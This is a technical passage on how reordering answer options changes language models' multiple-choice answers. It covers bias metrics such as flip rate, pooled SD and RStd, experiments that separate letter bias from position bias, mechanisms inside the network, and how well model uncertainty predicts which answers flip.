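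The gap also does not measure how often reordering the options changes an answer. A question that GPT-4 got right in 23 of 24 orderings would add as much to the gap as one it got right in only one. A model that always answered A would have the maximum gap of 100 points, although it would score 25% on any test with a balanced key. The gap therefore describes the worst case, which is useful for judging what a deliberate attack could do, but it does not estimate the error in an ordinary score.

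When all three statistics use the same orderings, they have a fixed relationship:

$$\text{accuracy range} \;\le\; \text{sensitivity gap} \;\le\; \text{flip rate}$$

The accuracy range is the smallest because it is computed with all the correct answers moved to the same letter, so gains on some questions can offset losses on others. The flip rate is the largest because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

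### One bias score from two kinds of behaviour

Many studies summarise bias in a single score, such as the pooled selection-rate standard deviation (pooled SD). To compute it, researchers pool a model's answers across all questions and orderings, calculate the share that fall on each letter, and measure how far these shares are from equal. Ok and colleagues proved that, with balanced orderings, pooled SD equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew.

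Suppose a model chooses "heat" under all four rotations of a question's options. "Heat" appears once at each letter, so the model answers A, B, C and D once each. The same is true of any question where the model always chooses the same text, whether that text is right or wrong. Any unevenness in the total letter counts must therefore come from questions where the chosen text changes with the option order.

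Let $f(r)$ be the share of all answers at letter $r$, and let $g(r)$ be the same share among flipping questions only. Stable questions make up $1-F$ of the total and contribute $1/K$ to each letter, so

$$f(r) = (1-F)\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r)$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Every letter's distance from an equal share is therefore $F$ times its distance among the flipping questions. The standard deviation scales in the same way:

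$$\underbrace{\mathrm{SD}(f)}_{\text{pooled SD}} = \underbrace{F}_{\text{flip rate}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{SD}(g)}_{\text{positional skew}}$$

Two invented models show what the pooled SD can hide.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Flipping questions' answers at A, B, C, D | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.346 |
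| Pooled SD | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 0.37, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.37, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 |

Model X changes its answer on twice as many questions as Model Y, but it leans towards A only moderately on those questions, while Model Y almost always answers A on the questions where it changes. Their overall letter shares are identical, so any score calculated from those shares would be the same for both. Ok and colleagues found a similar pair among real results. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA had nearly the same pooled SD but opposite combinations of flip rate and skew.

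The flip rate is more closely tied to uncertainty, while the skew mainly reflects letter preferences. Separating the two also matters when researchers test a bias correction, since a change in either could lower the pooled SD.

RStd splits in a similar way if every question appears once with its correct answer at each letter. Let $h_j$ be the accuracy on flipping questions when the correct answer is at letter $j$. Stable questions are right at every letter or wrong at every letter, so they add the same amount to each recall. This leaves

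$$\mathrm{RStd} = F \times \mathrm{SD}(h), \qquad \text{accuracy range} = F \times (\max_j h_j - \min_j h_j)$$

Only $h$ requires the answer key, and the two measures can also give different results. For example, suppose a model alternates between heat and light over the four rotations of the radiator question, starting with heat. Its answers are A, C, C and A. If heat is correct, the model is right when heat is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D, so accuracy depends heavily on position. If electrical were correct, the same answers would all be wrong, and the accuracy range would be zero.

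The product formula fails when the orderings are unbalanced. If "heat" appears at A four times and at D once, a model that always chooses "heat" will answer A more often even if it has no preference for that position. With four random orderings per question, the pooled SD typically differed by about 16% from the product of the flip rate and the skew. Ok and colleagues show how to correct the formula without an answer key, by subtracting the unevenness introduced by the stable questions' orderings.

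When a model chooses the same wrong answer text under every option order, that answer adds nothing to the flip rate, the pooled SD, RStd or the sensitivity gap. A model that did this on every question would get zero, the best possible score, on all four, so these statistics should be reported with accuracy.

### Changes that happen without reordering

Some models give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer after reordering may have nothing to do with the order. Researchers can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by taking the most probable letter from the logits, which should be the same on every run. Closed models behind an API may still vary, even at a temperature of zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two OpenAI models as judges of which of two responses was better, and found that a temperature of zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove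 it.

The control is to repeat one ordering and compare how often answers change across the repeats with how often they change when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues' repeated calls to three closed models, covered earlier, provided this control. They also asked the same MMLU questions in the three other rotations.

| Model | Answers changed on repeating the same order | Answers changed between two orders | Flip rate over four orders |
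|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

The first two columns can be compared fairly because each compares two calls. The flip rate compares four calls, so random variation has more chances to produce a change. For GPT-6 Luna, the first two columns differ by 4.2 points (16.8% and 21.0%). Comparing its flip rate of 34.2% with its repeat rate of 16.8% gives a difference of 17.4 points, which greatly overstates the effect of order.

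For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the same question. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear additional effect of order. Without the repeated calls for comparison, all three flip rates could have been attributed to order sensitivity.

However, order can affect the model's answers even when the two rates are similar, and the difference between the rates doesn't measure the size of that effect. Suppose a model picks Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40% in one order, and the reverse in another. Two calls with the same order disagree 48% of the time, and two calls with different orders disagree 52% of the time. The difference is only 4 points, even though reordering has reversed the model's usual answer. Several calls per order would reveal this by showing how often the model gives each answer in each order.

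A model can give almost the same verdict each time it sees the options in the same order and still be influenced by their position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models as judges and found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, but also one of the highest position-bias scores, 0.192.

Yagubyan uses "flip rate" for the share of repeated trials that disagree with the most common verdict on a question. If 43 of 50 trials favour one response, the flip rate is 14%. The definition used for option orderings instead counts a question as flipped if its answer changes at all, so Yagubyan's average of 13.6% is not comparable with the flip rates of Ok and colleagues. Yagubyan's trials also randomised the order of the two responses, so the average combines the effects of order and chance.

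## What makes a model favour one letter or position?

A model that answers A too often may favour the letter A or the first place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes both possibilities. Letter bias could arise because a token such as "A" is more common in English text than "D". Position bias could, for instance, lead a model to favour the last option because it is the most recent in the prompt. In the usual layout, A is first and D is last, so either bias could produce the same answers.

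Moving the correct answer from letter to letter can't distinguish letter bias from position bias. When the benchmark did this with questions about teaching, some models avoided D, which could be due to the letter itself or to its position at the end of the list.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position with two ablations, experiments that scramble or remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

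In the first, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so a list might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter then appears in each position about equally often. A preference for one position is therefore spread evenly over the letters and doesn't affect RStd, which compares recall across letters. Any remaining unevenness in recall should come from the letters themselves. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 points.

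The second ablation removed the letters, so the model had to write out the option it chose. RStd then measured how much recall varied between positions, so any remaining bias should be position bias. RStd fell to 1.0. With all 14,042 MMLU questions, chance alone would give an unbiased model of similar accuracy an RStd of about 0.7, which leaves very little to attribute to position bias. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter bias was the main cause of selection bias, although earlier work had mostly attributed it to position.

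The result was less clear for some of the other 19 models.

| Model | RStd with letters | RStd without letters | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy without letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 | 67.2% | 66.7% |
| llama-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| llama-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 | 53.1% | 49.3% |
| llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 50.8% | 44.7% |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 64.0% | 58.9% |

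Removing the letters made the bias of the two Llama 2 models slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models' letter and position biases had been partly cancelling each other out. If a model favours both the letter D and the first place in the list, each preference partly hides the other until the two are tested separately.

The second ablation also has a problem, because removing the letters changes the task. For open-weight models, the researchers scored the option texts instead, much as in the older option-text format, so some of the fall in RStd could come from the change in scoring.

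An experiment in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) bears on this objection. It kept the letters in the prompt and changed only the scoring, which used the option texts instead of the letters. RStd on MMLU still fell for nine of 11 models, by as much as 12.6 points for Llama 2 7B chat. Much of the improvement may therefore come from no longer asking for a letter, whether or not the options are labelled with letters.

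That still fits the letter-bias explanation, since a tendency to produce "A" can't help an answer scored on its text. But it weakens the other half of the argument, because a preference for the first position might affect the answer mainly when the model has to name a letter. The RStd left after removing the letters would then underestimate the position bias in an ordinary test.

### Repeating the test, with rare symbols

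Alzahrani and colleagues also repeated the shuffling test on their 11 open-weight models, moving each option together with its letter. In another test, they replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols: œ, §, a Cyrillic letter and ü. The table gives RStd on MMLU for six of the models.

| Model | Usual letters | Letters shuffled | Rare symbols | Usual letters, option texts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
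| phi-2 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 39.1 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 5.1 |
| Yi 34B | 5.2 | 4.6 | 12.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.5 | 23.7 | 32.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 12.8 | 5.2 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 11.0 | 1.9 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

If the models were biased only towards letters, shuffling should leave RStd about the same. It stayed within one point for only four of the 11 models. For Llama 2 70B chat it fell from 11.0 to 1.9, which by the logic of the original test means that nearly all of the model's bias was position bias. For Llama 2 7B it nearly tripled. An opposite position bias may have been masking a strong letter bias, or the strange lettering may have made the questions harder for the model, whose accuracy dropped from 41.8% to 32.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues judged the test inconclusive, and the spread of these results supports that judgement.

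Using rare symbols instead of letters raised RStd for all 11 models, although by only 0.01 points for Llama 2 70B. This is evidence against the idea that letter bias comes from how common "A" is in ordinary text, because if that were true, unfamiliar symbols should reduce the bias. With the rare symbols, phi-2 reached 39.1, close to the 43.3 that a model would score by giving the same answer every time. More familiar symbols ($, &, # and @) raised RStd for nine of the 11 models.

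However, these symbols always came in the same order, with œ first, so the test, like the one with A to D, could not separate a preference for a symbol from a preference for its position. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore shuffled the rare symbols on three MMLU subjects. RStd was lower than with the fixed order for nine of the 11 models, which suggests some position bias. But it stayed above 15 points for nine of the 11, and chance could produce only around five points, even though these subjects contain only a few hundred questions. Many of the models apparently preferred some symbols to others, even though the symbols had no natural order and were rare in text.

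Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how much each bias contributed or explain why either occurs.

### Reversing letters and places separately

The reversals Wei and colleagues used allow a cleaner comparison, for example between a hypothetical model that always answers A and one that always picks the first option in the list.

| Change | List | Always-A model picks | Always-first model picks |
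|---|---|---|---|
| None | A. Sydney, B. Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| Texts reversed | A. Canberra, B. Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Letters reversed | B. Sydney, A. Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Lettered options reversed | B. Canberra, A. Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |

The usual test, reversing the texts, changes both models' answers, while each of the other two reversals changes only one.

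Some real models came remarkably close to these extremes. On the two-option Winogrande questions, Wei and colleagues found these fluctuation rates:

| Model | Letters reversed | Lettered options reversed | Texts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 23.9% | 10.3% | 34.6% |
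| Gemini Pro | 15.1% | 45.6% | 61.6% |

The 7B model almost always chose by position, while the 13B model chose by letter. Reversing only the texts would have shown practically the same bias in both.

Letter bias and position bias can also counteract each other. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B chat changed 52.9% of its answers when only the options' letters changed and 50.8% when only their positions changed, but 27.8% when both changed.

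Across six datasets, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to position than to letters in 17 of 18 cases. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its answers when the positions moved and 24.2% when the letters moved. This seems to contradict the earlier ablations for GPT-3.5, but the two studies used different versions of the model, and RStd misses changed answers that don't add up to an overall preference. If GPT-3.5 was influenced by which option came just before another, for example, it could change many answers without favouring any position. Its overall preference may therefore have come mostly from letters, even though moving the positions changed more of its answers.

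These experiments show that letter bias and position bias both exist, and that which is stronger depends on the model and the task. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to remove the bias, because Zheng and colleagues' correction method, PriDe, estimates the two preferences together.

### Where models put the answer in their own questions

Models also show position preferences when they write multiple-choice questions and place the correct answer themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models to write questions about school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models to write questions about images. None of the ten language models spread the correct answers evenly across positions in the school-subject questions. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek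 models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost every model used D too rarely.

Tang and colleagues then asked for four options without letters, plus the text of the correct one. The correct answer came first more often than it had with letters. Removing letters had the opposite effect on gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, but that model was answering questions whose options were already written. A model writing a question has to produce the options in some order, and it may be easier to write the right answer first and then invent the wrong ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the letters act as cues that help a model vary where it puts the correct answer.

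Instructing models to balance the answers made the placement more even, especially for reasoning models. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to an even spread on the tasks based on articles and images, but smaller models still struggled to balance the answers.

If such questions go into a test, their uneven key will raise the score of any model that favours the same letters.

### Why place can matter inside the network

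Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A transformer processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Attention updates each hidden state with information from other tokens, but in a decoder-only model a causal mask blocks information from later tokens. The hidden states for option A's text therefore contain no information about the other options, while those for option D's text can include information from A, B and C.

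Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what the mask does over many layers. In a simplified case with three tokens, each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The table shows how much of the third token's information comes from each original token.

| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
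|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

After the first layer, the second token's hidden state already contains information from the first. When the third token attends to it, it receives the first token's information again by this indirect route. More layers add more of these routes. For a network made only of attention layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the first token's share approaches 1, while the share of any later token $j$ after $t$ layers shrinks at least as fast as

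$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1.

Position encoding, which gives the network information about where tokens are, can pull the other way. Several common types reduce attention to distant tokens. With the simplest of these, whose strength is $m$, the greatest influence comes from tokens at a distance of roughly

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

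With ten layers and $m = 0.1$, this is about 95 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, and raising $m$ to 0.5 cuts it to about 15. Rotary encoding, which Llama models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own hidden state forward past the attention step. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes these connections in the calculation. With them, the first token no longer has to end up with all the influence. In a network of finite depth, influence is often U-shaped, highest for tokens at the beginning and end of the text.

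This explains why an option's position can matter, but not why a particular model prefers a particular option. Decoder-only models all use a causal mask, yet llama-30B favoured A and gpt-3.5-turbo favoured C. A U-shaped pattern should also help the first and last options, but several models favour the middle ones. The theory describes how much each token influences the network, not how often the model chooses an option, so a model might use the text at A heavily and still reject A.

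### An experiment on the causal mask

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested the effect of the causal mask by giving 21 decoder-only models reading-comprehension questions with the passage either before the question and options or after them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. When the passage comes last, the mask prevents the options' hidden states from including any information about it.

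To check that this was the cause, Ok and Lee intervened in the network. With the passage first, they blocked attention from the option tokens to the passage, and accuracy fell by 26.8 points. With the passage last, they replaced the options' hidden states with those from the passage-first run, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. BERT-type models, which have no causal mask, scored almost the same in both layouts.

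The drop also depended on where the correct option was. Moving the passage to the end lowered the score by 22.4 points when the answer was at A and by 9.9 points when it was at D, the option nearest the passage.

This is strong causal evidence that the mask can make a prompt's layout matter. It is only indirect evidence about option order, because Ok and Lee moved the passage rather than reordering the options. The same mechanism should change an option's hidden states when it moves from A to D, but their interventions don't show how much of the flip rate this explains.

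### From the chosen option to a letter

Letter bias needs a different explanation, which researchers have looked for in the steps that turn a choice into a letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) finds that the model first evaluates the options and selects a winner, then binds the winner to its letter. The paper did not test for position bias, but a preference for a letter could enter at the binding step even if the model had selected the right text.

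Much of a model's preference for one letter comes from its attention heads, the attention units that run in parallel in each layer. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and identified a group they called correct letter heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the letter beside the correct option and raise that letter's probability. When the researchers randomised the labels, their account of how the heads recognise the right letter held only partly. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes another kind, decision heads, which attend mainly to the option texts.

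*Answer, Assemble, Ace* located the step in smaller models with activation patching. The procedure, for a question the model gets right in both versions, is:

1. Run the question with the correct answer at A.
2. Run it again with the correct answer at B, and save the hidden states at the last token.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one layer's hidden state with the saved one.
4. Check whether the answer changes from A to B.

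*Answer, Assemble, Ace* found that replacing the hidden state at layer 24 of 32 in OLMo 7B Instruct decisively changed the letter the model chose, and traced the effect to a single attention head. Later layers then raised the chosen letter's probability, mostly through one to four heads per layer. Because the experiment intervened on the model, it shows that layer 24 helps determine the answer. But it used only questions the model answered correctly, so it is stronger evidence of how the model normally binds answers to letters than of how binding goes wrong.

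When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the labels in the prompt only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same, switching at layer 23. This didn't happen with the numbers 1 to 4, which are common labels. The late switch could help explain why rare symbols disrupted the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, since the network has fewer layers left after it.

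### Parts of the network that favour a letter

The most direct evidence about letter bias comes from GPT-2, an early model that strongly favours A. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) found that a few attention heads, mostly near the final layers, contribute to this preference. In one example where B was correct, two of these heads attended more to the "A" in the list than to the "B". They also found stored vectors in the feed-forward layers that promote "A". Changing one of these vectors substantially reduced the bias, which shows that it helps cause the preference. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites later causal work by Yang and colleagues, who identified attention heads that contribute to bias towards option symbols.

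Lists of such heads should be treated with some caution. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a method for attributing bias to individual heads and found that two interpretations of its reference point each selected ten heads, only two of which were the same. The method's reported concentration of bias in the late layers also failed to reproduce in all eight combinations tested.

Tang and colleagues looked for the reason models favour certain positions for the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. They trained a small classifier to predict where the correct answer would go, using the model's hidden states for a question it had just written. The classifier did better than chance, even though the model hadn't yet written any options. This result is a correlation, because the hidden states could contain that information without it affecting where the model puts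 the answer.

They therefore followed it with an intervention on Llama 3.2 3B. They took 200 questions whose answers the model had put at A, and calculated the average difference between hidden states that led to B and those that led to A. Adding a large multiple of this difference moved the answer to B in 22.2% of cases, compared with 8–10% for random changes of the same size. So the hidden states influence where the answer goes, but most answers did not move. Some of the changes also altered the question. For example, a question about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent.

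Other findings are only correlations. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the letter A has an early lead at layer 20, which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* tentatively attributes to how common the token is. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared sets of labels in vision-language models. Accuracy was higher for the sets where certain attention heads attended more clearly to one label, but attention and accuracy could both depend on how familiar the labels are.

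At a larger scale, Ok and colleagues found the link between positional skew and letter preferences across 41 open-weight checkpoints and 12 benchmarks. This fits the idea that a model's letter preferences determine which option it picks when its answer is unstable. But when the letters are in their usual order, A always comes first, so their estimate can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position.

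### What training data can explain

Training data alone can't determine which letter a model favours. A model might learn to favour C if C were the correct answer more often in the exam questions it learned from, but Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference among models of different sizes trained on the same data. For example, Wei and colleagues found that on the ARC science questions, the 7B Llama 2 chat model picked A 57.4% of the time and never picked D, while the 13B chat model picked A only 1.4% of the time.

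Training data can still contribute to position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight. When the match was equally likely in every position, deeper networks favoured earlier positions more. When the match was always either first or last, networks with position encoding did well at both ends and worse in the middle, a pattern that didn't appear with the unbiased data. Because the experimenters controlled the data, this is causal evidence, although the networks were far simpler than a language model.

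Examples in the prompt can also change the preference without further training. llama-30B avoided C when given no examples and favoured it when given five. In question writing, unlike in answering, Tang and colleagues found similar preferences within model families. Shared training data could explain this similarity, but so could a shared design or training method.

Ok and Lee tested whether training data explains their passage effect and concluded that it is not the main cause. The effect was nearly the same size in nine base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and five examples of the passage-last layout raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. This is good evidence against instruction tuning as the source, but weaker evidence against the original training text, which a base model and its tuned version share.

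Zheng and colleagues suspect that selection bias comes from an interaction among the model's size, the training settings, and the content and order of the training data. Testing this directly would mean training the same language model more than once, changing only how often each letter is the right answer.

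## Why do answers change mainly when the model is unsure?

A model that favours the letter A still answers B, C or D to many questions, so this preference alone can't determine which answers change when the options are reordered. In their 2023 study of GPT-4 and InstructGPT, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that an answer flips only when the model is unsure between its top two or three options and position bias favours one of them in a particular arrangement. They added that the direction of the bias can depend on the question.

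### Early evidence without confidence scores

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had no direct measure of either model's confidence, so they looked for doubt in three indirect ways.

They first compared error rates with sensitivity gaps, the differences in accuracy between the best and worst orderings. The two rose together across five benchmarks. However, testing two models gave only ten data points, and part of the correlation is arithmetic, because when a model is nearly always right, there are few questions that a bad ordering could make it get wrong.

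They then found that more than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was order-sensitive were also order-sensitive for InstructGPT. One of these asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale. The leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive", which are close enough in meaning that a model could easily be unsure which to choose. But InstructGPT was order-sensitive on 43% to 74% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, so an overlap of about 60% could arise by chance.

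Finally, they asked the models whether more than one choice could be a highly probable answer. The models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. The paper gives no comparable figure for the other questions, and a model that answers yes to nearly everything would produce the same result.

To test the part of the conjecture about position bias, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had each model rank the options, then deleted all but the top two without changing their order. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, went from 84.3% to 84.2%. InstructGPT's accuracy on high school chemistry fell from 44.8% to 37.9%. They took these results as a sign that position bias still affected the choice between the top two options, although uncertainty between those two would also leave accuracy about the same.

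The researchers' best evidence came from moving the two leading options. GPT-4 was most likely to pick its first choice from five options when that choice was at A and the runner-up was at E. On CommonsenseQA, switching between this arrangement and its reverse reproduced 63% of the sensitivity gap. Across both models and all five benchmarks, the most influential placements reproduced between 20% and 72% of the gap. A good part of the order effect therefore seems to depend on where the two leading options are. However, the researchers chose and tested the placements on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates these percentages.

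They also fixed the two leading options in less influential positions and reordered the rest, which shrank the gap to between 1% and 38% of its original size. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because fixing two of three options leaves only one possible ordering, and fixing two of four leaves only two. The gap would have shrunk wherever they had placed the two options.

Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, a later summary of the work, adds that log probabilities and the models' own confidence estimates also supported the conjecture. Zheng and colleagues objected that the original study never separated the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter. That distinction affects what to call the bias, but the conjecture works the same way whether the bias is toward a position or a letter.

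### Preference times belief

The conjecture becomes precise with a simple model that Zheng and colleagues used as the basis for their bias correction. It treats each option probability as the product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the text beside it:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{w(\ell)\,c(o_\ell)}{\sum_j w(j)\,c(o_j)}$$

Here $w(\ell)$ is the preference for letter $\ell$, $o_\ell$ is the text listed at that letter, and $c(o_\ell)$ is the model's belief in that text. The sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The letters stay in their usual order, so $w$ includes any position bias.

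With two options, say Canberra and Sydney, only two numbers matter. The belief log-odds, $m$, measure how strongly the model favours Canberra for its content, and $b$ measures how strongly it favours A over B:

$$m = \ln\frac{c(\text{Canberra})}{c(\text{Sydney})}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{w(A)}{w(B)}$$

Dividing one option's probability by the other's and taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln\frac{q(\text{Canberra})}{q(\text{Sydney})} = \begin{cases} m + b & \text{with Canberra at A} \\ m - b & \text{with Canberra at B} \end{cases}$$

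The model chooses Canberra when this number is positive. Its answer therefore flips when $m+b$ and $m-b$ have opposite signs, which happens exactly when

$$|m| < |b|$$

The table applies this to two questions with the same letter preference. Log-odds of $x$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| Belief $m$ | Letter preference $b$ | Probability of Canberra at A | Probability of Canberra at B | Result |
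|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.40 | Flip (the model answers A both times) |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.77 | No flip |

Without a letter preference, the model would assign Canberra a probability of 0.60 on the first question and 0.88 on the second. The same preference changes the model's answer to the first question but only its confidence in its answer to the second.

The probability 0.77 appears in both rows. Someone who tested a single ordering could see 0.77 on either question and could not tell which answer would flip under another ordering. So even if this model were exactly right, the top-two gap under one ordering would predict flips imperfectly.

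How unsure the model must be for its answer to flip also depends on the size of the bias. With $m = 2$ and $b = 3$, Canberra has a probability of 0.99 at A and 0.27 at B, so the answer flips even though the model looks almost certain in one order. With $m = 0.1$ and no letter preference, Canberra has a probability of 0.52 in both orders, so the answer doesn't flip. A model that is close to undecided can therefore give a stable answer if it has little bias.

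With more than two options, the comparison is between the leading option's margin over the runner-up and the spread of the letter preferences. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two strongest beliefs, then across all possible orderings the answer flips when

$$\ln c_1 - \ln c_2 < \max_\ell \ln w(\ell) - \min_\ell \ln w(\ell)$$

An answer is most likely to change when the model's top answer is at the least favoured letter and its second choice is at the most favoured one. Rotating the options may never produce that arrangement, which is one reason rotation tests show fewer changed answers than tests of every ordering.

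### Where the model can fail

The formula assumes that a model's belief in an option doesn't depend on the option's position, and that its preference for a letter doesn't depend on the text beside it. Zheng and colleagues' equations do let the letter preference vary from question to question.

The first assumption is doubtful for decoder-only models. Because of the causal mask, the model can't use later options when it processes an earlier one, so reordering the options could change the belief itself. The answer might then flip even without a letter preference.

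The formula also assumes that a bias multiplies the odds by the same factor, and so adds the same amount to the log-odds, whether or not the model is sure. If a model relied more on option letters when it had little other information, the link between uncertainty and changed answers would be even stronger than the formula implies.

Two-option questions can't test any of this, because setting $m$ to the average of the two log-odds and $b$ to half their difference will exactly fit any two probabilities a model gives. Four options in four rotations are a stricter test, because three differences in belief and three in preference must explain 12 independent log-odds.

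Some of Zheng and colleagues' results fit the idea of a modest, fixed letter preference well. When they divided out an estimate of that preference, the answers that changed were mostly ones in which the language model had little confidence, and the new answer was typically among its original top two. But dividing probabilities by modest numbers changes little except close calls, so this result is weak evidence about how the network produces its answers. Averaging over rotations also changed some high-confidence answers and more often promoted the option that had originally ranked last, which a modest, fixed preference can't explain.

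Ok and colleagues found another problem when they divided out a single estimated preference for a whole benchmark, because the flip rate barely changed. If every question shared the same preference and the formula held exactly, the flips should have disappeared. The estimate may have been inaccurate, the preference may differ between questions, or the formula may be wrong in some other way, and the results don't establish which. They also added artificial letter preferences to models' logits, but they note that this doesn't show models form their own preferences by addition. The formula is best treated as a first approximation.

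### Predicting a flip from one ordering

Researchers can measure doubt directly in open-weight models. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues did this for 446 combinations of model and benchmark. They measured the top-two gap with each question's options in their original order and checked whether the answer flipped across the rotations. For each combination, they calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a question whose answer flips has a smaller gap than one whose answer stays the same. The table gives the medians.

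| Flipping questions compared with | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| All stable questions | 0.85 |
| Stable questions, least accurate third of combinations | 0.78 |
| Stable questions, most accurate third | 0.91 |
| Questions answered correctly in every rotation | 0.88 |
| Stable-wrong answers | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.85 strongly supports the part of the conjecture about doubt. The gap is much worse at separating questions whose answers flip from those with stable wrong answers, probably because models tend to be less sure of stable wrong answers than of stable right ones. This may also explain why the AUC is higher for accurate models, since most of their stable answers are correct and have large gaps.

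This result could be circular in two ways. First, the gap comes from the original answer, which also helps determine whether the question counts as a flip. Second, accuracy alone could explain the result, because easy questions tend to have both large gaps and stable answers. Ok and colleagues tested both possibilities on questions with at least three options.

| Test | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| No control | 0.865 |
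| Original answer left out when counting flips | 0.819 |
| The same, where the original answer was right | 0.837 |
| The same, where the original answer was wrong | 0.633 |
| Only questions answered wrongly in every rotation | 0.760 |
| Original answer left out, questions matched on correctness and difficulty | 0.752 |

For the second row, a question counted as flipping only if the answers in the other rotations disagreed with one another. The AUC dropped a little, so the overlap explains only a small part of the result.

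Every question in the fifth row has an accuracy of zero, so the two groups differ only in whether the model moved between wrong answers or kept the same one. The gap still separated them reasonably well. For the last row, Ok and colleagues compared each question only with others where the model's original answer was also right, or also wrong, and where other models had done about as well. The AUC was still 0.75, which suggests that the gap measures how closely the options compete, beyond how hard the question is.

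The 0.633 is less encouraging because it means that when the original answer is wrong, a small gap is only a modest sign that the answers in the other rotations will disagree.

### Flip rates and accuracy

More accurate models also flip less. Across the 446 combinations, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. The correlation is so strong partly because high accuracy limits how often answers can flip.

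To see how much of the correlation the cap explains, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by its cap, the highest value its accuracy allowed. They then shuffled these fractions among combinations with the same number of options and multiplied each by the cap of its new combination. Any correlation that remains after the shuffling comes from the cap.

| Combinations | Observed correlation | Median correlation from the cap alone |
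|---|---|---|
| Two options | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Four options, accuracy above 75% | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Four options, accuracy of 75% or less | −0.88 | 0.00 |
| Ten options | −0.98 | 0.00 |

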